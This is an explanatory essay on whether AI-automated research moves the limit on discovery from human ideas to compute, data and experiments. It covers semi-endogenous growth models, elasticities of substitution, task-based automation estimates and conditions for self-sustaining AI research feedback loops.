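# Whether automated research shifts the bottleneck from human ideas to compute, data and physical experimentation

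## How growth models describe research and its limiting inputs

Research requires thinking up ideas and judging them, as well as instruments, materials, data, computing power and, in medicine, patients willing to take part in trials. AI systems now do some of the thinking that until recently only people could do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) see signs over the past year of a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If thinking becomes abundant and the other inputs do not, the limit on discovery may move from human ideas to compute, data or physical experiments. Economists already had tools for studying this problem because they have long wanted to know why living standards grow and what could stop that growth.

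Suppose a laboratory has an endless supply of good hypotheses but can run only 100 tests a year. An AI system that doubles the supply of hypotheses would not help it, but another test bench would help immediately. More thought can still help indirectly, by improving the choice of which 100 hypotheses to test. If one test in twenty succeeds, the laboratory makes five discoveries a year. Better selection that raises the success rate to one in four would give 25 discoveries from the same benches, though even perfect selection would give only 100. Extra thought can therefore substitute for extra tests up to a point, and much of the disagreement about automated research is about where that point lies.

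### Research with a single input

An idea production function is an equation for how much new knowledge a given amount of research effort yields, given what people already know. The standard one goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually stand in a measure of productivity for it, such as output from given workers and machines, or the number of transistors on a chip.
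- dA/dt is the amount of knowledge that research adds per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research and makes the units match.
- λ (lambda) captures duplication. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas in a year. At λ = 0.5 they produce only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them do the same work.
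- φ (phi) captures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Above zero, old knowledge makes researchers more productive. Below zero, the easy discoveries have gone and each further one costs more.

To find the growth rate of knowledge, g, divide both sides by A. That gives g = θ L^λ A^(φ−1). As long as φ is below 1, a larger A pulls the growth rate down and a larger L pushes it up. Growth stays steady only if the two forces cancel. With the number of researchers growing at a rate n, the upward push is λn and the downward pull is (1−φ)g, so in the long run

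g = λn/(1−φ).

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and research effort growing by 4% a year, knowledge grows by 4/3, or about 1.3%, a year.

If the number of researchers then stopped growing, knowledge would still accumulate, but more and more slowly. Starting from that 1.3% growth rate, knowledge would take 175 years to double, compared with 52 if the rate held steady, and another 1,400 to double again. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research produces the growth, but lasting growth needs ever more research effort, which in a world without AI ultimately means more people.

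*The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a later review (Jones, 2022), reports that research employment in the OECD countries, broadly the rich ones, grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003, close to the 4% in the example. From 2003 to 2018 it grew by only 2.8% a year, which would cut long-run growth in the example to about 0.9%. Automated research is appealing partly because it might replace this slowing source of growth in L.

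Paul Romer's 1990 model, the starting point for this literature, corresponds to φ = 1. The stock of knowledge then drops out of the growth equation, leaving g = θL^λ. A constant number of researchers sustains exponential growth forever, and (with λ = 1) doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that the model does not fit the record of the industrialised countries, where the number of researchers had risen enormously but growth rates had not. In *Growth*, a short review of competing models, Jones (1998) distinguishes idea-based models by their scale effects. A change in population affects the long-run growth rate in some and the long-run level of income in others.

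This difference matters a great deal for automation. Suppose AI doubles research effort once, and effort then resumes growing at 4% a year. In Romer's case, growth is forever twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. With φ = −2, the growth rate doubles at first but then falls back to 1.3%, and knowledge ends up about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been (a factor of the cube root of 2).

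The boost can take a long time to fade, though. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2%, with a long-run rate of 1%, would take 14 years to get halfway back to that rate when 1−φ is 3, and about two centuries when it is 0.2. The same review attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950 to population growth. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 points, and most of the remainder came from more schooling, more people in work and a better match of talent to jobs. Apart from population growth, these are all one-off changes in the theory, yet together they accounted for most of this growth for more than half a century. AI could therefore raise growth for decades even if it has only a level effect.

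If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, and growth speeds up even with a constant staff. Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability). They express the condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If 1% more A raises the yearly flow of improvements by less than 1%, growth in A dwindles unless inputs grow; if it raises the flow by more than 1%, growth accelerates even with constant inputs. They note that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Better AI can also do research, which adds a further feedback loop that the single-input model cannot represent.

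### How much harder ideas have become to find

The main evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper essentially divides productivity growth by the number of researchers to get research productivity, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. If Romer were right, research productivity should stay constant, and growth should rise and fall with the number of researchers.

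Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. They found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, productivity growth held steady or declined while research effort rose several times over.

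Chips are the mildest case of ideas getting harder to find that Jones reports, as measured by 1−φ in the growth equation, although the 18-fold increase in research effort makes them look like the most extreme. Chip density grew by around 35% a year, so that effort produced an immense amount of progress. With λ = 1, the value of 1−φ for chips is about 0.2, which means that each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next by about 15%. For the whole economy, 1−φ is about 3, and each doubling of productivity makes the next one require eight times as much effort. For corn and soybeans, the value is 6 or 7. An AI system that multiplied research effort tenfold, once, would therefore produce enormous progress in a field like chips but very little in a field like corn breeding.

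*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a similar figure for the American economy from the same work: a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. A tenfold rise would roughly double productivity.

Rival "second-wave" growth models keep Romer's constant returns to research but apply them to each product separately. As population grows, firms invent more products, so the number of researchers per product, and therefore growth, stays roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues meant their studies of single products to rule this out. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks they did not, and cites an objection from Aghion and co-authors: a product may get harder to improve until entrepreneurs drop it for a new one with more room for improvement. Studies that follow corn or chips for decades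 would then find falling research productivity even if the economy as a whole avoided it by moving to new products.

Trammell still guesses that harder ideas explain most of the long slowdown in progress per researcher. The same essay also shows that most second-wave models awkwardly imply that society could have grown at explosive rates all along by concentrating its research on fewer products. The one exception Trammell found, a model by Alwyn Young, avoids this by assuming severely diminishing returns to putting more researchers on the same product at the same time. In the extreme version, there is a maximum speed at which a production process can improve, however many researchers work on it. That maximum would limit automated research even if it had enough ideas and equipment.

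Another problem is how L is measured. As an analysis published by the OECD explains, Bloom and colleagues divided total research spending by the wage of scientists. This gives the number of scientists the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries, though much of it went on equipment and materials. The method is a sensible way to express effort as one number, but it hides what the effort consisted of. If experiments had become more expensive while ideas stayed as easy to have, measured research productivity would fall just as if ideas had become harder to find. We can tell from the data that progress costs more, but not whether thinking or testing accounts for the increase.

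### Adding a second input

To separate the two, replace the number of researchers in Jones's equation with research effort, R, and build R from two parts. Call the first part C, for cognitive labour: the thinking part of research, by people or by AI. Call the other E, for experimental compute, the computing power that AI researchers use to try out ideas. (E could equally be test benches, or places in a clinical trial.) The usual way to combine them is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights it reads

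R = [½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Measure both inputs as multiples of their present level, so that C, E and R all equal 1 today.

The key parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that makes the best use of its budget raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by σ%. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like the hypotheses and test benches in the earlier example. At σ = 0, they must be used in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one is useless. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having very little of the other.

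The borderline case, σ = 1, is called Cobb-Douglas. The formula above is undefined there, but its limit is R = C^½ E^½. A 1% increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort by half a percent, however lopsided the mix of inputs. Jones uses this form in a simple model where machines take over some research tasks.

If AI increases cognitive labour while compute stays fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling when σ is below 1. The exponent on C is then negative, so the term for cognitive labour shrinks towards zero as C grows, leaving only the compute term. At σ = 0.5, for example, the exponent is −1 and the term is ½ divided by C. The ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which equals 2 at σ = 0.5 and roughly 5.7 at σ = 5/7 (about 0.71). There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

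| σ | Research effort with 10 times the cognitive labour | With 100 times | With unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The other columns may matter more in practice than the last one, which gets most of the attention. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in thinking already brings research effort to nine-tenths of its ceiling, and the next tenfold increase adds almost nothing. Between σ = 0.71 and σ = 1, the difference at a tenfold increase is fairly small (2.4 against 3.2), even though only the first has a ceiling. These two cases are hard to tell apart using data in which the mix of inputs has changed only modestly, although they imply quite different futures.

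The equal weights are also an assumption. An input's weight corresponds roughly to its share of spending today. If a laboratory spends four-fifths of its budget on compute, unlimited thinking at σ = 0.5 would raise its research effort by only a quarter. If compute took one-fifth of the budget, research effort could rise to at most five times its current level. The value of σ may also change with the time available, since a laboratory with years to reorganise can plausibly find more ways around a shortage of experiments than one with a month.

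Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs to AI research: human labour, experimental compute, inference compute (the computing power that runs AI models, including those working as researchers), data, and training compute. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce relative to the others that adding more of them barely raises output. The list includes human labour because AI may help with some parts of the work but lack, for instance, the taste to choose a good research direction.

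The examples so far hold compute fixed, which is unrealistic. If compute grows, the ceiling rises with it. If λ = 1 and φ = −2 again, and experimental compute grows by 4% a year while AI makes cognitive labour grow by 40%, the result depends on σ. With σ below 1, research effort eventually grows at 4%, the rate of the slower input, and knowledge grows at 1.3%, as in the first example. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, research effort grows at 22%, the average of the two rates, and knowledge at about 7.3%. So with complements, n in Jones's formula becomes the growth rate of the slowest-growing necessary input instead of the growth rate of the number of people.

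### What a shift of the bottleneck can mean

People who say that the bottleneck in research has moved may be referring to different observations. Another example of how these observations can differ is a case where both inputs grow by 4% a year with σ = 0.5, and AI then causes a one-time tenfold increase in cognitive labour.

A shift in the bottleneck could mean a change in which input is scarce. Before the jump, 1% more compute or thinking raised research effort by 0.5%. Afterwards, 1% more compute raises it by 0.91%, and 1% more thinking by 0.09%. This meaning is the closest to the definition above but the hardest to observe, because it concerns what would happen if a laboratory had slightly more of one input.

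Spending is easier to observe. If the laboratory pays for each input according to what it contributes, compute's share of spending rises from 50% to 91%. Jones notes that when σ is below 1, the input that becomes relatively scarce generally accounts for a growing share of spending. But compute's share can also rise when compute becomes more abundant. With σ = 2, a tenfold increase in compute would raise its share from 50% to 76%, because laboratories would use the abundant compute in place of people. A rising share for compute is therefore evidence of a compute bottleneck only if something is also known about prices and σ.

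The claim can also be about time. If a project takes 26 weeks of thinking followed by 26 weeks of testing, and AI cuts the thinking to one week, testing goes from half of the project's duration to 96% of it. Researchers will feel that they spend most of their time waiting for results, but the project finishes in 27 weeks instead of 52, and no test takes longer than before. A long stage also does not necessarily limit how much a laboratory discovers in a year. With enough equipment to run many slow tests side by side, a laboratory can produce results as fast as it has ideas. A laboratory that can run only 100 tests a year is limited by that number, and would be even if each test took an afternoon.

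The most consequential meaning of "bottleneck" is that growth slows, but whether it has slowed depends on the comparison. In the example, research effort jumps by a factor of 1.8, and the growth rate of knowledge rises from 1.3% to 2.4% a year. Research is then faster than ever even though compute is the bottleneck, and it is slow only relative to a forecast that ten times the thinking would bring ten times the progress. Over the following decades, growth drifts back to 1.3% if compute keeps growing by 4% a year. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate would fall towards zero, however much thinking AI supplied.

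## Models in which the steps left to people set the pace

AI takes over some research tasks before others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds a growth model on this observation. The model treats research as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary, rather than as a single quantity of thinking. Machines take over one task after another, and people do the rest.

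The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, so a shortage of any one of them limits total output. A weak link is an essential task that stays slow while the others speed up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-rings leaked in the cold. Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of economic development after the O-rings.

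William Baumol noticed a related pattern in 1967. When machines make one sector very productive, its prices fall, people buy only somewhat more of its output, and a growing share of spending goes to sectors that improve slowly. This has happened to farming in most rich countries. Economists call the pattern Baumol's cost disease. In research, as AI made literature searches and data analysis nearly free, almost the whole cost of a discovery would come from the steps AI could not yet do. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations of the wider economy, the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are expensive.

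### How far partial automation can go

Suppose machines can do a share α of research tasks, in unlimited amounts. The L researchers leave those tasks and spread themselves over the rest, so each remaining task gets L/(1−α) of them. Research effort can then rise to at most

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so automating 90% of the tasks raises output to at most 100 times what the researchers could produce alone, and automating 99% raises it to at most 10,000 times. At σ = 0.3, where the tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the limits are about 27 and 720 times.

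The factor of 100 is the product of two factors of ten. The first comes from moving the whole staff onto a tenth of the tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many people. The second comes from the other nine-tenths of the tasks, which no longer limit output. Only the second is available if the remaining tasks depend on equipment instead of people, because a laboratory can retrain a data analyst for other work but cannot convert staff into equipment. If the last tenth of the tasks needs test benches and no more can be added, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 10, not 100.

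Although these ceilings are very high, economists use the same model to argue that automation will be gradual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers part of the explanation by applying the task model to AI research. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute. Better capability raises the ceiling but supplies no labour, and a laboratory can get close to the ceiling only if it has enough AI labour to make the automated tasks abundant.

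The table applies Tadepalli's formula at σ = 0.5 and gives both AI labour and research effort as multiples of what the human staff can do alone.

| AI labour | Research effort if AI can do 90% of tasks | If AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI adds labour equal to ten times the staff, the laboratory has eleven times its old workforce whether AI can do 90% or 99% of the tasks. If AI adds 1,000 times the staff, going from 90% to 99% makes the effective workforce ten times larger. These numbers cover only the effect of replacing human thinking with AI thinking, because Tadepalli leaves aside the possibility that experimental compute runs short.

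The other part of the explanation is that the ceiling takes time to rise. If machines took over 2% of the tasks that people still do each year, they would need about 115 years to reach 90% of all tasks and another 115 to reach 99%. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises a hundredfold in each of those periods, which is only 4% a year.

### Steady growth and explosions

That 4% can stand in for growth in the number of researchers. Write x for the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and n for the growth rate of the number of researchers. Aghion and colleagues find that knowledge then grows in the long run at

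g = [x/(1−σ) + n]/(1−φ),

as long as the supply of machines grows fast enough that people stay the scarce input. With x = 2%, σ = 0.5, φ = −2 and no growth at all in the number of researchers, g is about 1.3% a year, the same as in the earlier example of a research staff growing by 4% a year. A single burst of automation would have only a level effect.

Under other conditions growth can be faster than this, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date. Fully automating goods production is enough to cause this, because the economy can then replace every worker by building more machines, and new ideas keep improving the machines. In the second kind, a true singularity, output becomes infinite by a definite date. Fully automating research can cause one if φ is above zero. In the simplest version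 of their equation, a starting growth rate of 2% a year and φ = 0.5 would put the date a century away.

If φ is below zero, growth in that same equation slows even with no people involved. As they put it, AI may fix whatever is wrong with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Since most estimates put φ well below zero, automating research alone may not cause growth to explode. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating R&D would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to start it.

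All of this assumes σ is below 1. Even if it is only slightly below, machines could do 99% of the tasks without setting off an explosion, because a single task they cannot do prevents it. At σ = 1, partial automation can be enough. If output is proportional to knowledge and machines do the same share of tasks in production and in research, growth explodes once that share passes one-third for φ = 0.5, or three-quarters for φ = −2. (Philip Trammell found and repaired an error in the published proof.)

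Aghion and colleagues also consider weak links that would survive full automation. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem, which limits the share of heat an engine can turn into work, leaves little room for further improvement. If a superintelligent system made most tasks infinitely productive, growth would depend on how much tasks like power generation could still improve. The lasting limit on discovery could then be the laws of nature rather than human thought.

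### Applying the model to research and development

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Benjamin Jones (2026) reduces any forecast about a research field to three questions: what share of the tasks AI can do, how much better than people it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

If σ = 0.5 and the staff stay on their old tasks, research effort roughly doubles when AI does half of the tasks 100 times as well as people do. It rises 5.3-fold when AI does 90% of the tasks only ten times as well. So in a field where AI is already very good at a few tasks, extending it to new ones raises research effort far more than improving it at the old ones. How much the tasks depend on each other matters about as much, since at σ = 0.3 the 5.3-fold rise shrinks to 2.6-fold.

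Benjamin Jones is optimistic about AI's creativity. In his account, most research directions lead nowhere, and people search close to what they already know. They do worse the further they move from their own field, and this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. AI models are less limited in this way because they are trained on work from many fields. DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, suggested ten times as many stable materials as people had known of. But somebody still has to find out whether a suggested material is useful, and choosing what to investigate is often only the start of a project. Jones is therefore much more cautious about how far AI can speed up research as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper on automating research reaches a similar conclusion, that bottlenecks may limit the effect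 on growth even when AI automates research and development itself.

### What past automation suggests

The values of σ and the automation rate have so far been made up. Charles Jones and Tonetti try to estimate them from American economic history. In their model, a firm can do any task with machines or with people, and it switches to machines when they become cheaper. At the moment of switching, both cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later because machines keep improving at the task, while people hardly improve at all.

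To measure the automation rate, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector, and then to judge decade by decade how far firms had automated each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that the automated share of tasks in American private business as a whole was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks per year.

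Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, that effect alone would have raised labour-augmenting productivity (roughly, output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income) by 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4%, a year. The actual increase was 2.3%, which leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity combined. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, still grew by 1.2% a year. Machines did about a third of the work by cost, so to account for that growth they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry the gap was at least 9.5 points.

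This is a minimum only if the tasks that firms automate tend to have above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess and long calculations, are often easy for machines, and the other way round.

They also estimate that if machines had improved as they did but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping because the other tasks limit output. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for anyone hoping to speed up research with AI, since it implies that most of the benefit comes from automating new tasks.

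The results depend much more on the automation rate than on σ. At σ = 0.1 the loss is still at least 57%, but if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true value, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that machines improved faster. Earlier drafts also gave different results. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two authors gave in February 2026, reports a gap of 5 points and attributes about half of past growth to automation. The March version gives 3.6 points and 87%, and carries a warning that its numbers may change.

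They give two arguments that σ is below 1. First, estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should be too high for σ itself because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines get cheaper. Second, although computing power has grown enormously, the share of national income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, as should happen if σ is below 1.

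With σ this low, even an unlimited supply of one input raises output only a little. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and infinite free software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 18%. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of a related essay by Charles Jones puts the gain at 19% for half of the economy's inputs. Both calculations hold the output of every other task constant, so they exclude what the displaced workers would do next and any new ideas the AI would have.

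### The simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti add new ideas when they run the model forward. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set φ to −2, based on estimates from Bloom and colleagues, and assume population grows by 1% a year. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so a task that is hard to automate slows discovery and production equally. This assumption keeps the model manageable, but it rules out the possibility that AI advances quickly in research while haircuts and plumbing stay unchanged.

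They fit the order and timing of automation to the record since 1950. Since that record cannot show what happens to the last few tasks, they consider three scenarios: machines eventually do every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or the share done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. The three long-run outcomes are impossible to tell apart for the next 75 years, even though growth very slowly approaches 19% a year in the case where the human share shrinks towards zero.

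The faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones called this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and showed updated figures, in which growth rises from 4.7% to 7.3% and then to 13%. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, it reaches 13% in 2040. The figures for the slow scenario hardly changed.

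The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the intuition for the delay. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. (Tools like GNoME already make some of these decisions.) The essay adds that the harms may not be delayed in the same way. An attacker needs to break only one link in the chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage.

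### Objections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Its single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks, whereas companies have every reason to aim their research at the tasks that slow them down. This seems right about the equations but weaker as a reason to expect faster growth, because firms have always wanted to get rid of their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume they did. The measured automation rate already includes the results of those efforts. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" as a separate input. The existing model arguably covers these too, since an AI system that does a task alone counts as a machine that is good at it. Digital workers might still differ from other machines in how quickly companies can make more of them.

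Another of Coey's suggestions, that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, would change the results more because it would raise φ. If φ rose from −2 to −1 in the slow scenario, with everything else the same, the feedback from ideas to output would be 50% stronger and growth would eventually explode. Benjamin Jones's evidence that people struggle outside their own specialities is a reason to expect some increase, though the fishing pond analogy is a reason to expect less than one might hope. Nobody has measured φ for research done mainly by AI.

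The most important objection for the near future is about speed. Bayesian Investor agrees with much of the framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker by about 2030. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Charles Jones's answer, in the May talk, is that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet also looked revolutionary, yet average growth stayed at 2% a year for 150 years. He also notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the breakthrough races of 2005.

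Neither side can settle this with the historical record. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for when growth eventually explodes, and with their other numbers the threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year. Their estimate for private business is 1.7%. That estimate relies on a language model's judgment of which tasks American firms had automated by 1957, which is surely not accurate to 0.05 percentage points, so the data do not show whether the economy has been above or below the threshold. They do support the claim that automation at anything like the past rate would take decades to change growth much. The two sides disagree about whether AI will keep to that rate. The forecast of capable robots by 2030 is also an extrapolation, from a much shorter trend.

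*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers some theoretical support for the idea that the last tasks will be automated slowly. In its model, machines learn tasks from data. Even when they eventually take over everything, each halving of the share of work left to people takes longer than the last, whereas at a constant automation rate every halving would take the same time. Growth can still explode once the economy reinvests its output in more machines.

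Bayesian Investor also argues that the weak links left after 2030 will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such constraint. Once machines do everything, output depends only on machines, and there is no limit on how many the economy can build. This is how incomes become infinite before 2060 in the model. If land, energy or minerals were in fixed supply and machines could not replace them, the slow scenario would look much the same for decades, but output in the fast one would reach a limit. The objection is therefore a reason to expect faster growth while people are the weak link, and slower growth than the model allows after that. More AI labour would then help only as far as it sped up the building of power plants or reduced the number needed.

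## Models in which AI progress feeds back into research and its inputs

The models so far treat AI much like other machines, in that it takes over tasks and the extra output pays for more of it. But unlike tractors, AI systems already help to design their successors. When researchers find a better training method, it yields a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps them find the next method. However, the remaining improvements are harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

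### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition by following a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency around the loop while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Suppose the rise makes AI models p% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the yearly flow of algorithmic improvements by q%. The trip around the loop then adds pq% to the flow. Past discoveries also change the flow directly, by φ%, where φ is the same number as in Jones's equation. The growth rate is the flow of improvements divided by the stock, and the stock has just grown by 1%, so the growth rate rises only if

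φ + pq > 1.

With more loops, one multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the products. If the total exceeds 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the total, because a scale that doubles p also halves q, leaving their product unchanged.

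If φ = 0.2, p = 2 and q = 0.5, then φ + pq is 1.2. This is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, and the first ten take 5.8 years in total. If AI is less useful to researchers and q is only 0.3, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows. The second doubling then takes 1.15 years, and the first ten take 20 years. AI still accounts for most of the sum in this case, contributing 0.6 of the 0.8.

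The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that this does not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. An explosion requires the product pq to exceed 1−φ. With λ = 1, that threshold was about 0.2 for computer chips and 3 for the American economy, so the same loop could cause an explosion in a field like chips but die out in most others. They roughly calculate that today's loop in AI research is below the threshold but getting stronger.

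### How a scarce input weakens the loop

A loop that passes today may soon stop passing, because p and q can change. Suppose 1% more AI capability means 1% more cognitive labour, and research combines cognitive labour with a fixed amount of experimental compute, equally weighted and with σ = 0.5. Then q starts at 0.5, as in the passing example, but falls as ideas accumulate faster than they can be tested. Once cognitive labour has risen by half, q is down to 0.4 and the total is exactly 1. By then algorithmic efficiency has risen by only 22%, which takes less than four months at the starting pace, and growth slows from that point. With σ = 0.71 the acceleration lasts until efficiency has risen by 64%, and with σ = 1 it does not end.

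A shortage of inference compute also lowers q, because even a very capable model adds little to research if the laboratory can run only a few copies. A shortage of human judgement lowers q too if people still have to choose which results to pursue.

Data and training compute affect p, the step from better algorithms to better models. Researchers disagree about how important data is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and work by Anson Ho and co-authors suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from existing data. Some gains from data, such as those from filtering out bad web text, come only once. But AI systems could help build the environments in which models learn by trial and error, and the loop would then produce part of its own data.

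For training compute, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes the model a hundred times more capable, and raising it further does nothing. There is some evidence that real algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. This may be partly because researchers expected ever more chips and looked for methods that would use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for different methods, so the historical pattern may exaggerate how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

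AI is also likely to improve some parts of model training more than others. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient raises it by a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. They expect bigger gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

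### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and contrast them with broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. An AI system could become very good at optimising training code without getting much better at running a hospital. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, with little effect on most of the economy.

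Broad capabilities accelerate too only if their link to algorithms does not weaken too fast. In the passing example the total was 1.2, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency weakens the link by 0.3%, which exceeds that margin, broad capabilities still improve, but more and more slowly. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while other practical work depends on data that nobody has collected. Easily checked work such as mathematics and programming would probably benefit first. The gains could still spread to other work. For example, a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

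### How long each round takes

All of these equations assume that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, a laboratory has to run experiments, train a model and deploy it before the model can help develop its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, however large the improvement in each cycle.

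Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work in which AI researchers double computing speed in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If no round can take less than a month, because of how long it takes to train a model or make a chip, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But after about four years it still doubles every month, which is a factor of 4,096 a year. Ord's result is therefore a good reason not to take a predicted date for a singularity literally, but it gives much less reason to expect moderate growth.

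Research effort may also be hard to use all at once. Alwyn Young's growth model, for example, caps the speed of improvement. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, considers a cap that rises as technology advances. If the cap rises at least as fast as research inputs, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without causing an explosion. Nobody seems to know which case applies to AI systems. They can share everything they learn, which should help them work in parallel, but many copies of one model may produce the same ideas.

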